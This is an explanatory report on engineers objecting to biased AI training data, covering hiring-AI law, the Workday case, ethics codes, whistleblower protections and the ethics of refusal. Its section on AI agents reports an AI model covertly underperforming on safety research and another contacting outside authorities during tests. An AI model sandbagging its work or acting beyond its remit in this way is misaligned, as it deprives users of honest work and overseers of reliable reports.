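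Almost anyone would call a picture of a Black Viking king an error, but the principle is hard to apply where there is no single correct answer. The video generator that Cai and colleagues studied nearly always showed "a person" as a man. A developer who brought the share of men closer to half would in some sense be manipulating sexual representation, but would also be making the output more accurate. Showing a higher share of women among chief executives than there is in reality would be harder to defend on those grounds.

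The order applies to what agencies buy, and says the government should be hesitant to regulate private use of AI. A company that sells to both the government and the public may still prefer to train one model for all its customers. Agencies must write the principles into their contracts, and a vendor that breaks them may have to pay for removing its model.

### State and city laws

Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and from using postcodes as a proxy for them. It also requires employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions. California's civil rights regulations have expressly covered automated hiring tools since October 2025. Employers there must keep the relevant records for four years,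 and their testing for bias, or failure to test, is relevant to a discrimination claim.

Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from defending against discrimination claims by arguing that AI made the decision, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to requiring the kind of test an engineer might ask for. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor compare selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity every year, and must publish a summary. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, and the law doesn't forbid employers from using a tool that does badly in the audit. According to Mills, the penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day.

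Many employers appear to have ignored the law or found a way around it. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because an employer can decide for itself that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. The state comptroller's office criticized the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

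In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order criticised a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", arguing that it might force models to give false answers. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so employers still have to follow state AI laws unless a court or Congress overrides them.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

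The leading American case on biased hiring software is the suit Derek Mobley filed against Workday in February 2023. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Mobley said that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that recruited through Workday and been rejected every time. According to HR Dive, the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that a program had made them. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability.

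The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) summarises the complaint's allegations about training data. Mobley says that Workday's tools rely on biased training data, and that one of them learned only from a company's current employees, so it would favour similar people. He also says that this tool could detect that an employer disfavoured a protected group and then recommend fewer people from that group. These alleged faults are the same as those in the hypothetical company's records, but Workday says that the tool merely connects employers to other companies' AI.

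Workday is a vendor, so Mobley first had to show that discrimination law covers it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint, but in July 2024 she allowed an amended version to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an "agent" of the employers. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday's software, which was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The EEOC, under the previous administration, had supported him. For engineers at vendors, the ruling means that their own employer may be directly liable, not just its clients.

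On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, which each person must choose to join. At this early stage the court asks only whether the members plausibly have the same complaint, and if they do, other applicants are notified of the case. Lin held that they shared one complaint, the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them. Workday objected that the group might number hundreds of millions, but she replied that widespread discrimination, if it occurred, was no reason to leave people uninformed. A Workday spokesperson correctly told KEYT that the ruling relied on "allegations, not evidence".

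Workday then argued that the federal age law lets only employees, not applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, as HR Dive reports, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled on several additions to the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she let the plaintiffs use California's discrimination law even if they lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from California. She also allowed a claim about proxies for disability. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software can detect signs of illness such as employment gaps for medical leave. Lin threw out a claim about Asian American applicants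 and another that treated Workday as the employer, without deciding whether either was true, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

Workday denies discriminating. It told Claims Journal that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and not at traits such as race or age, and that it tests its products rigorously (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). But a tool that ignores those traits can still rely on proxies for them. Test results broken down by group would be a better answer.

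The plaintiffs have since asked to represent much larger groups, a request Columbus' BIN 1230 covered in September in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two replies that Workday filed on 10 November 2026. One opposes nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. The other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. If she agrees, those people would have to sue individually, and few could afford to gather the evidence.

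Workday makes four main arguments. First, there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, because each employer decides which features to switch on. Second, the three features in dispute can't be treated as a single system, because they came from two companies and learned from different data. Third, recruiters decided whom to reject. Fourth, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the plaintiffs had not obtained data on it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

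Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from almost 500 that had not. This makes it harder to infer from a long run of rejections that the program is biased. But it is not strong evidence that the program is fair, because when nearly every employer rejects an applicant, that applicant's results can't show a difference between the two groups of employers. A useful test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, with and without the features.

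Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software disadvantages any group, that its training data is biased or that anyone was denied a job because of a score. No court has made a final decision that a vendor is liable as an agent, either. The Justice Department's June opinion interprets Title VII, so it could help Workday against the federal race and sex claims, but the age and California claims come under other laws.

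Cases like this one are still rare. According to Claims Journal, experts suggest that many applicants don't know when employers use AI, and that suing over new technology is complicated. A lack of court judgments is therefore poor evidence that hiring models are fair.

### What the professional codes ask of engineers

Four American codes of ethics are particularly relevant. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, revised its code in 2018. The ACM and the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) wrote a separate code for software engineers in the 1990s. The IEEE also has a short code for all its members, and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has one mainly for licensed engineers.

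| Code | Avoiding discrimination | Reporting risk | Declining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | Take action not to discriminate, and avoid creating systems that disenfranchise or oppress people | Report any signs of risks that might result in harm | Let ethical judgement be the final guide to whether to take an assignment |
| Software Engineering Code | Consider disadvantages that limit people's access to the benefits of software | Report significant issues of social concern to the employer or client | Approve software only with good reason to believe that it is safe and has passed suitable tests |
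| IEEE | Treat everyone fairly and do not discriminate | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public | No duty specific to harmful work |
| NSPE | Treat everyone without discrimination | If overruled when life or property is in danger, notify the employer and any appropriate authority | Withdraw if a client insists on plans that break engineering standards |

The ACM code addresses discriminatory products most clearly. It states that technology can create new inequities or worsen existing ones, and that failing to design for inclusiveness may amount to unfair discrimination. Members should also take "extraordinary care" with machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess it frequently or not deploy it. The IEEE and NSPE codes have more general rules on how members treat people, so a reader could take them to cover colleagues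 and clients but not strangers whom a model rejects.

Under the Software Engineering Code, engineers should use "only accurate data derived by ethical and lawful means", and only in properly authorised ways. They should also watch for outdated or flawed data. An engineer could cite these clauses to object to using scraped photographs that nobody had permission to use, or tweets that annotators had wrongly labelled abusive.

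The clauses are less useful against the hiring records. The company obtained them lawfully, and they accurately show what its recruiters decided, even if prejudice lay behind the decisions. The engineer would do better to argue that nobody authorised this use, since applicants sent their CVs to get a job, not to train a model. She could also argue that the records measure ability inaccurately, though that stretches the wording.

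All four codes are firmer about reporting than about refusing. The Software Engineering Code says an engineer should identify, document and report significant social concerns to her employer or client. This kind of flagging would cover the gap in the hiring records even if she didn't yet know its cause. The ACM code goes further and says that whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders fail to act on a risk. It also says that members should assess the situation first, because careless reporting can do harm. The NSPE code's duty to go over an employer's head applies when life or property is in danger, so it might cover a medical model that misses disease but would be hard to apply to a hiring model.

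None of the codes explicitly says that an engineer must refuse to train a model on biased data. The ACM code comes closest to leaving the choice to the engineer, saying that a professional's ethical judgement "should be the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment". But this sentence appears in a principle about competence, after a passage on what to do if you lack the expertise for a job, so it is unclear whether it was meant to cover harmful projects.

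The Software Engineering Code supports a conditional refusal. If nobody has compared the model's error rates for men and women, the engineer lacks good grounds to believe that it has passed suitable tests and should not approve it. She could still work on it, and approve it after the tests. The code also bars managers from asking engineers to do anything that conflicts with it and from punishing them for raising ethical concerns.

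Only the NSPE code explicitly requires engineers to withdraw. They must do so, and notify the proper authorities, when a client or employer insists on plans that don't meet applicable engineering standards. A bridge designer can look up the load that a beam has to carry, but standards for bias in AI, such as IEEE 7003, are voluntary and mostly describe a process for a team to follow. An engineer therefore can't usually show that a dataset breaks a required standard.

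### Whether the codes have any force

A professional code has the most force when someone can take away an engineer's right to work. American states license engineers, and a licensing board can suspend a civil engineer who approves an unsafe bridge. Most software engineers have no licence, because states generally exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products and software companies don't ask for one. The council that writes the licensing exams introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and the council dropped it in 2019.

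The ACM and IEEE can expel a member who breaks their codes, but many engineers belong to neither and don't need to belong to get a job. These societies also can't make a company follow their rules. If a manager orders an engineer to use the hiring records, the code gives her a reason to object but doesn't by itself protect her job. That protection depends on employment and whistleblower law.

Reading a code may not affect people's decisions much either. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios, each describing an ethical problem at work. The researchers told some participants to consider the ACM code and found no observable effect on their answers compared with a control group's, among either the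 students or the professionals.

The participants were answering hypothetical questions and had only just been shown the code. Years of training in it, or a manager who took it seriously, might have more effect. A direct question about the data in hand, which worked well in Boyd's experiment on datasheets, may also be more effective than a general statement of principles.

McNamara and colleagues also tested whether a code changes what people decide, not whether it helps them once they have decided. An engineer who has already decided to object may find it easier to tell her manager that the profession's code requires her to report the problem than to rely on her personal opinion. The experiment could not show whether this makes managers more likely to listen.

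## What happens when engineers object or refuse?

Managers sometimes act on an engineer's ethical objection, especially when the fix is cheap or makes the product work better. They are less willing to give up a product or a client. Little of the evidence is about biased data specifically. Most comes from surveys and interviews about ethical concerns in software generally, and from a few well-documented cases.

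### What objectors did

*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 115 survey responses from software engineers about work that had troubled them, and on interviews with 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). A few people worried about discrimination, including one whose employer wanted a program to sort people by demographic group for marketing.

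One interviewee had a problem much like that of an engineer with a biased dataset. His client wanted software that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties when checking whether they qualified for insurance, and the rounding would have wrongly denied some people cover. He suggested that the program answer "maybe" for properties close to a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, so he quit.

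Others tried a range of responses, with varying success.

| Response | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fix | Track employees' phones only while they are on the work site | The manager shared the concern but said the fix was too much work |
| Negotiation | Argue that an understaffed team should check whether two photographs match, not identify strangers | The project changed direction |
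| Reassignment | Move to another project | The engineer stopped contributing, but did not stop the project |
| Ultimatum | Tell a manager to fire him or drop a rushed update to hospital software | Management reconsidered the update |
| Covert refusal | Write a deliberately poor program for getting past spam filters | Unknown |
| Resignation | Leave a consulting project | One client cancelled the project, but another company hired a replacement |

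Engineers had more success when their objections didn't threaten the business. One interviewee noticed a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes. The company was already nervous after several serious accidents in the industry, so it launched a big investigation and traced the fault to a data entry error. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in objecting, because his complaint was about payday lending itself.

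The engineer who turned his team away from identifying strangers was worried about bias and surveillance, but he told his managers that the team lacked the staff for the harder task. He got the result he wanted, though he gave his managers no ethical reason to refuse a similar project once they had more staff.

Resignation stopped a project only when the engineer was hard to replace. The engineer who had proposed limiting the phone tracking resigned, and later heard that the client had cancelled. Another engineer who quit thought his project had probably ended because nobody else on it was a competent developer. But Widder and colleagues also cite the data company Palantir, which continued a contract with American immigration authorities even though its chief executive said he had lost some of his favourite employees over it.

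Engineers tended to refuse covertly when they felt powerless, often while looking for another job. One engineer who had openly declined a contract later wished he had accepted it and done the work badly, because the company hired someone else. Covert refusal may delay a harmful product, but it leaves no record of the problem for the next engineer.

Refusing was easier for engineers with savings, seniority or no dependants. Immigrants on American H-1B work visas had less freedom, because if they lose their job, they must quickly find another or leave the country. Hostile workplaces discouraged people from speaking up, and so did friendly bosses they didn't want to disappoint. One engineer found it easier to object when working remotely, because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

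Even people who kept their jobs could suffer badly for objecting. A contractor in the aid sector raised concerns about a job-matching application whose makers did not properly vet employers. The director replied that he couldn't fire someone under contract, but that the sector was small and the contractor's career in it was more or less over. Others described anxiety and depression, and one was so distressed that he vomited in the car park before work.

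These accounts can't show how often each response works. Widder and colleagues recruited volunteers by advertising for people with ethical concerns. An engineer whose manager promptly fixed a problem may have seen little reason to answer, and one who never noticed a problem would have had nothing to report. The researchers say their results don't show how common any concern is.

### How many engineers speak up

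Miklian and Hoelscher (2026), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. They asked what the developers would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could help monitor citizens. Of the developers, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

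The 26% does not estimate how many engineers would refuse biased data, because Miklian and Hoelscher asked a hypothetical question about surveillance and their sample was not random. They also counted refusing and escalating together, so the share who would refuse outright may be much smaller. But the survey suggests that many engineers carry out work they dislike, since more than half of respondents regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

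*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from institutions that taught some AI ethics. When choosing a job, most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. Those who had applied to companies whose conduct troubled them often said they needed the money, and one respondent said they would take "an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Another common explanation was that ethical employers were impossible to find.

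A survey of people's own workplaces gives a more encouraging picture. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, questioned 217 software practitioners in many countries. Of the 181 who answered the question, 38% said that an employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The researchers then asked those who saw ethical issues in their employer's software what they had done about them:

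- 19% rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues.
- 25% rarely or never had the ability to intervene.
- 61% felt that their employer valued their opinions on these issues.
- 27% said that sharing their views rarely or never influenced the product.

Most of those who spoke up thought it made a difference at least some of the time. People who spoke up more often also reported having more influence. Speaking up may be more effective than engineers expect, or people may speak up mainly where managers already listen.

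Women were more likely than men to raise concerns with senior colleagues and to feel that their opinions counted. Black respondents were more likely than white ones to say that their views had influenced the product. Olson and colleagues conclude that marginalised practitioners are more sensitive to ethical problems and better able to address them. But the two largest groups in their sample, with about 60 people each, were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones. The survey therefore can't separate the effects of sex and race from those of working in different countries, where companies may treat objections differently.

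AI developers seem to see their responsibility for what they build as wider than their job description, according to *Excuses, excuses* (2025), a review of earlier studies. But they lack a professional community that could examine their choices, and often a workplace that lets them act on their views. They may also object to different things than the public does. In *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) show that AI developers' values differ significantly from those of the wider population.

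### Deborah Raji at Clarifai

One of the clearest accounts of flagging a biased dataset comes from Deborah Raji, who later led the *Actionable Auditing* study of commercial face-analysis programs. In 2017, as a student, she worked at Clarifai, an American image-recognition start-up, where she was helping to build a model to detect pornographic and other unsuitable pictures for clients.

Clarifai's model flagged harmless pictures of people of colour much more often than those of white people. The company had trained it on pornography as examples of unsafe pictures and stock photographs as safe ones. *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) reports that white people dominated the stock photographs but not the pornography, so the model was learning to associate dark skin with pornography.

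Checking the labels would not have revealed this fault, because the pornography and the safe stock photographs were all labelled correctly. The problem was who appeared in each set. Clarifai could have tried adding safe pictures of people of colour, then tested a trial model on such pictures to see whether that worked.

MIT Technology Review's *Inioluwa Deborah Raji* (2020) reports that Raji told the company about the problem, but it continued using the model. In TIME's *Inioluwa Deborah Raji*, she recalls that when she asked for more diverse data, she was told "it's hard enough to get any data". Metz suggests that the people who chose the data were mostly white men and didn't realise that it was biased. That may explain how the problem arose, but not why the company kept the model after Raji's warning. Her own account suggests that her colleagues thought fixing the problem would be too much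 trouble.

Clarifai has said little about the episode. Its chief executive, Matt Zeiler, told Metz that bias in face recognition was "an evolving and important topic" and that measuring it was an important step. The article he was responding to also described Raji's discovery that more than 80% of the faces in another Clarifai training set were white. The company did not respond to TIME. All the accounts of how colleagues reacted come from Raji, though they are consistent with one another.

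Raji did not refuse to work on the model, but she sent her code and results to Joy Buolamwini, then working on *Gender Shades*, and left Clarifai in 2018 to join her. According to MIT Technology Review, when Raji interviewed the three companies in that study, she found that they had changed how they trained their systems to account for a greater variety of faces. Publishing test results seems to have achieved more than her complaint inside Clarifai. One reason may be that the people a company's system harms are often not its customers. Raji told Silicon Republic that companies could easily ignore those people as long as their customers were content, so regulation was essential.

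### Timnit Gebru at Google

The best-known dispute between an AI company and an employee who criticised its training data led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020. The dispute was over a paper she had co-written, not a refusal to use a dataset. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* examined the risks of ever-larger language models, including one that Google used in its search engine.

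Some of the paper's criticisms were about data. In WNYC Studios' *Big Tech's Big AI Blind Spot*, Gebru argues that a huge collection of internet text mostly represents dominant views, which are often racist, sexist or ageist. She says people wrongly assume that such a large collection must represent a diversity of views.

Gebru says that after she submitted the paper to a conference, a Google manager told her to retract it or remove the names of Google employees from it. She did not know who had raised the objections, and according to WIRED (2021), she titled her written reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". She then told the company she would resign if it could not explain its demand and answer her other concerns. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately, and it cut off her email. Gebru says the company fired her, both for the paper and for criticising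 its record on hiring minorities.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave the company's version in an email to staff that he later made public. He wrote that Google received the paper for internal review a day before the conference deadline, although it required two weeks. The reviewers thought the paper overlooked recent work on reducing the energy use and bias of large models. Dean said Gebru had demanded the names of everyone consulted in the review, and had said she would otherwise leave on a date to be agreed. He wrote that Google respected her decision to resign.

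In both versions, Gebru set conditions and offered to leave if Google did not meet them. The versions differ on whether Google had good reasons for opposing the paper, and whether it accepted a resignation or dismissed her when it ended her employment immediately. Gebru had also emailed colleagues to criticise the company's diversity efforts. She said Google cited that email as a reason for making her departure immediate, so the paper may not have been the only cause.

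Gebru's ultimatum included an offer to resign, which let Google end her employment without calling it a dismissal. The engineer who refused to rush out the hospital update instead left his manager to choose between firing him and reconsidering the update.

Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru, lost her job two months later. She had searched her work email for evidence to support Gebru and forwarded some messages to another account. Dean declined to discuss the details but said she had broken the company's code of conduct and security policies. An engineer who copies company files to prove that she flagged a dataset may also give her employer a separate reason to dismiss her.

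The paper still came out in March 2021 and was widely read, partly because of the dispute. Dean told staff that Google would create rules to limit its reviews of sensitive research. But Google and its competitors kept building large language models from web text.

### Does withdrawing a dataset stop its use?

Sometimes the objectors succeed, and a dataset's creators withdraw it. In 2019, two collections used in face and person recognition were taken down by their creators after critics said that many of the people in them had not consented and that companies linked to mass surveillance had used the pictures. The collections were MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft had gathered from the web, and DukeMTMC, surveillance footage of people on Duke University's campus. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined what happened to both collections after they were withdrawn.

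The researchers analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited these datasets or a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild. VentureBeat reports that other websites still offered complete copies of both withdrawn datasets, some inside newer datasets with different names. Twenty public code repositories held models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. In the eighteen months after the withdrawals, more than 120 further papers used the two datasets.

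Withdrawing a dataset can also make misuse harder to control. Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but the licence disappeared when the company took down the website. Peng and colleagues could find it only in an archived copy. They recommend that creators keep the licence and documentation online and continue to monitor how people use the data.

In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also withdrew the dataset 80 Million Tiny Images, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs. Researchers had already drawn two test collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, from its images, and both are still widely used. This doesn't necessarily mean the withdrawal failed, since CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, such as cats and lorries, and none of the slurs.

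In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University found links to images of child sexual abuse in an even larger dataset, LAION-5B. It was a list of almost six billion links to captioned pictures on the web, and developers had used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German non-profit that had published the list, took it down. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. But deleting the links did not change the models that companies had already trained, or the copies of those models on other people's computers.

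A private dataset, such as the hypothetical company's 10,000 applications, is easier to withdraw than a public one because strangers can't download it. The engineer still needs to find out whether anyone has trained a model on the applications, because that model would keep the recruiters' preferences after the company deletes the records. Regulators can order a company to delete models too. In its 2023 case against Rite Aid, the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to delete its customers' photographs and any face recognition models built from them.

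### What the law protects

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. An engineer who objects to a dataset therefore needs a specific law that protects her. Her protection can depend on whether she reports the problem or refuses to do the work, and on what the model is for.

| Law | What it protects | Does it cover biased data? |
|---|---|---|
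| Title VII opposition clause (US) | Opposing unlawful discrimination at work | Only if it affects employment |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Reporting a suspected breach of the law, and refusing to take part in an actual one | Yes, if using the data breaks a law or regulation |
| *Pierce v. Ortho* (New Jersey) | Refusing work that violates a clear public policy | Only if a clear policy forbids its use |
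| EU whistleblower directive | Reporting actual or likely breaches of certain EU laws | Yes, if using the data breaks one of those laws |
| California's SB 53 | Reports by certain safety staff at developers of frontier models | No, mainly catastrophic risk |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Reporting breaches of federal law and serious dangers from AI | Yes, if using the data breaks federal law |

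The opposition clause of Title VII fits the hypothetical hiring engineer best. It forbids employers to punish someone for opposing a practice that Title VII makes unlawful. She doesn't have to prove the practice was unlawful, but she must have reasonably believed it was. If she told her manager that a model trained on the hiring records was unlawfully rejecting women, the clause would probably protect her. It may also protect a refusal, since the EEOC's 2016 guidance on retaliation counted refusing to obey an order that an employee reasonably believes is discriminatory as opposition.

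She would have less protection if she objected before the company had used the model on anyone, because an employer could argue that there was no discriminatory practice for her to oppose. She would also have to show that the company would not have punished her if she had not objected. The Justice Department's opinion against disparate impact might encourage employers to argue that her belief was unreasonable, but that argument would be difficult to make while the statute still recognises disparate-impact claims. The clause does not protect an engineer who objects to a biased medical model, because choosing patients is not an employment practice.

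California's section 1102.5 covers a wider range of subjects. It protects an employee who tells a manager or a public agency about something she reasonably believes breaks any state or federal law or regulation. It applies even if finding such problems is part of her job, as it would be for an engineer who tests models for bias. If she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

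The section also protects refusal, but on stricter terms. A California appeals court held in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) that someone who refuses to take part in an activity must show that it really would have broken the law. An engineer who isn't sure whether a dataset would lead to unlawful discrimination is therefore safer reporting her concern than refusing to use it.

A court may also protect an employee on grounds of public policy. The leading case for professionals is *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.*, which New Jersey's Supreme Court decided in 1980. Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company, opposed testing a medicine for infants and elderly people because it contained a large amount of saccharin, a sweetener some researchers then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued.

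The court ruled that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional code of ethics can sometimes supply that mandate. But Pierce lost because her general duty as a doctor to do no harm did not clearly forbid the research, and the company could not test the drug on people until federal regulators had allowed it. The court did not want employees to be able to stop research because of their personal morals.

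An engineer who relied on the ACM code could lose for similar reasons, since the code doesn't say which datasets are unacceptable. Her employer could also argue that training a model harms nobody until the company uses it, and that it can be tested before then. New Jersey's legislature later gave employees more protection through the Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986, which covers someone who objects to, or refuses to take part in, an activity she reasonably believes to be illegal.

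From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who report actual or very likely breaches through their employer's reporting channel or to the authorities. If an employer later dismisses someone who made a report, the employer must prove that it had another reason. The directive does not specifically address refusing to do the work.

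The delay to the AI Act weakens this protection for now. An engineer who reports a biased hiring dataset before December 2027 may have no breach of Article 10 to report. She could instead report a breach of data-protection law, which the directive already covers. EU equality law may also protect her. In *Hakelbracht* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that this law can protect an employee who informally supports a victim of sex discrimination. In that case, an employer had dismissed a shop manager after she objected to its rejection of a pregnant applicant.

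Some newer laws written for AI companies are less useful to people who report bias. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees who work on the most serious safety risks. It covers them when they report a breach of SB 53 or a danger from "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A hiring model that treated thousands of women unfairly would not meet that definition, though section 1102.5 could still protect the person who reported it.

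The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it remains a bill. It would protect reports of any breach of federal law in the development or use of AI, including unlawful discrimination. It would also protect reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A dataset that led to unfair but lawful treatment would usually fall outside both categories.

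### When an AI agent prepares the data

AI agents now do much of the work that an engineer might once have refused. An agent can merge hiring records, fill in missing values, choose a label and train the model, and the engineer may see only its summary. Few studies appear to have tested whether agents flag a biased dataset without being asked.

Agents sometimes object to other misconduct. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had occasionally contacted outside authorities in tests where it had access to email and was told to act boldly. In one test, it reported a company that seemed to be falsifying clinical trial results. But a biased dataset usually contains no sign that anyone has done wrong. The hiring records would look ordinary, and an agent would find nothing to report unless it compared the hiring rates of men and women.

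An agent may also refuse covertly. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI found that the drop correlated with the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause. If an agent did the same during a bias audit, its careless work could make a biased dataset look safe. The engineer can reduce this risk by asking the agent for the number of people and the error rate in each group, and recalculating some of the figures herself. She should also ask the agent directly whether the data could harm anyone, though Boyd's evidence that such a question works comes from people, not AI agents.

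AI agents also weaken an engineer's bargaining position. One person interviewed by Widder and colleagues argued that software developers had a duty to be stubborn about ethics because "This work doesn't get done without us". In 2022 a company that lost an engineer usually had to find another. A manager can now give much of that work to an agent, so a refusal may barely delay a project unless the company requires a named person to approve the data.

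## Should engineers refuse to use a biased dataset?

"Refusing" can describe several acts, and an argument for one may not support another. An engineer who asks for a test before she trains a model needs far less justification than one who gives the company's records to a newspaper.

| Act | What the engineer does | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Reports the problem on the record and keeps working | A reason to suspect a problem |
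| Conditional refusal | Declines until the company meets a stated condition | Going ahead without that test, repair or limit would be wrong |
| Outright refusal | Declines to use the dataset for this purpose on any terms | No available test, repair or limit would make the use acceptable |
| Resignation | Leaves the company | Staying would make her part of a wrong, or leaving would do more good |
| Public disclosure | Tells people outside the company | The harm outweighs her duty of confidentiality, and nobody inside will act |

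Hardly anyone argues against flagging. The disagreement starts when a manager has heard the objection and tells the engineer to go ahead anyway.

### Complicity and the replacement engineer

Someone who knowingly helps with a wrongful act shares responsibility for it, even if another person gave the order. The philosopher Michael Davis (1996) based a theory of whistleblowing on this idea in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*. Kenyon lists Davis's conditions in *Repercussions and responsibility*. An employee must speak out if she belongs to the organisation voluntarily, learned of the wrong through her work, and believes that the organisation is acting wrongly, that her work contributes to the wrong, and that it will probably continue unless she reports it. All three beliefs must be justified and true.

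An engineer who trains a model on hiring records that she considers sexist fits this description well. She turns the recruiters' past decisions into a rule that the company can apply to thousands of people. Davis wrote about disclosure, but his reasoning also supports refusal, because an engineer who declines the work doesn't contribute to the wrong. If she has already built the model, resigning quietly may not be enough, since the company can keep using it.

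Dozens of people may work on one model, and each could say that her own part was too small to matter. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) answered this excuse with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 beans. If each bandit took one villager's lunch, each would clearly have harmed someone. If each bandit instead took one bean from every plate, nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, but everyone would go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for harm equal to one lost lunch. By the same reasoning, if ten people build a model that wrongly rejects 50 women, each is responsible for the equivalent of five rejections.

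Glover's story doesn't answer the objection that if an engineer refuses, the company will give the work to someone else and all 50 women will be rejected anyway. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) argues that people should judge the good they do in a job by comparing it with the good their replacement would do. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. He applies the same reasoning to harm, so an engineer at a petrochemical company makes the climate worse only if she causes more emissions than her replacement would.

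This argument can make refusal look harmful. Suppose a careful engineer's model would wrongly reject 40 women and her replacement's would wrongly reject 50. If she refuses, ten more women lose a chance at a job. But her refusal might also persuade the company to replace the label, and suppose that would reduce the number to ten. If the probability of this is *p*, the expected number of wrongful rejections after she refuses is

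50(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 50 − 40*p*.

This is below 40 whenever *p* is more than one in four. An engineer can't know *p* precisely, but she may be able to estimate it roughly from how her manager has treated earlier objections. She can also increase *p* by refusing early, before the company has promised the product to a client.

Glover was a consequentialist, meaning he judged acts by their results, and he accepted that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thought people often overlook indirect effects. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his essay, gives the example of a small political party. One lost vote won't change the election result, but it makes the party look weaker and may lead other supporters to give up. An engineer who agrees to use a biased dataset may likewise make it harder for her colleagues to object to the next one.

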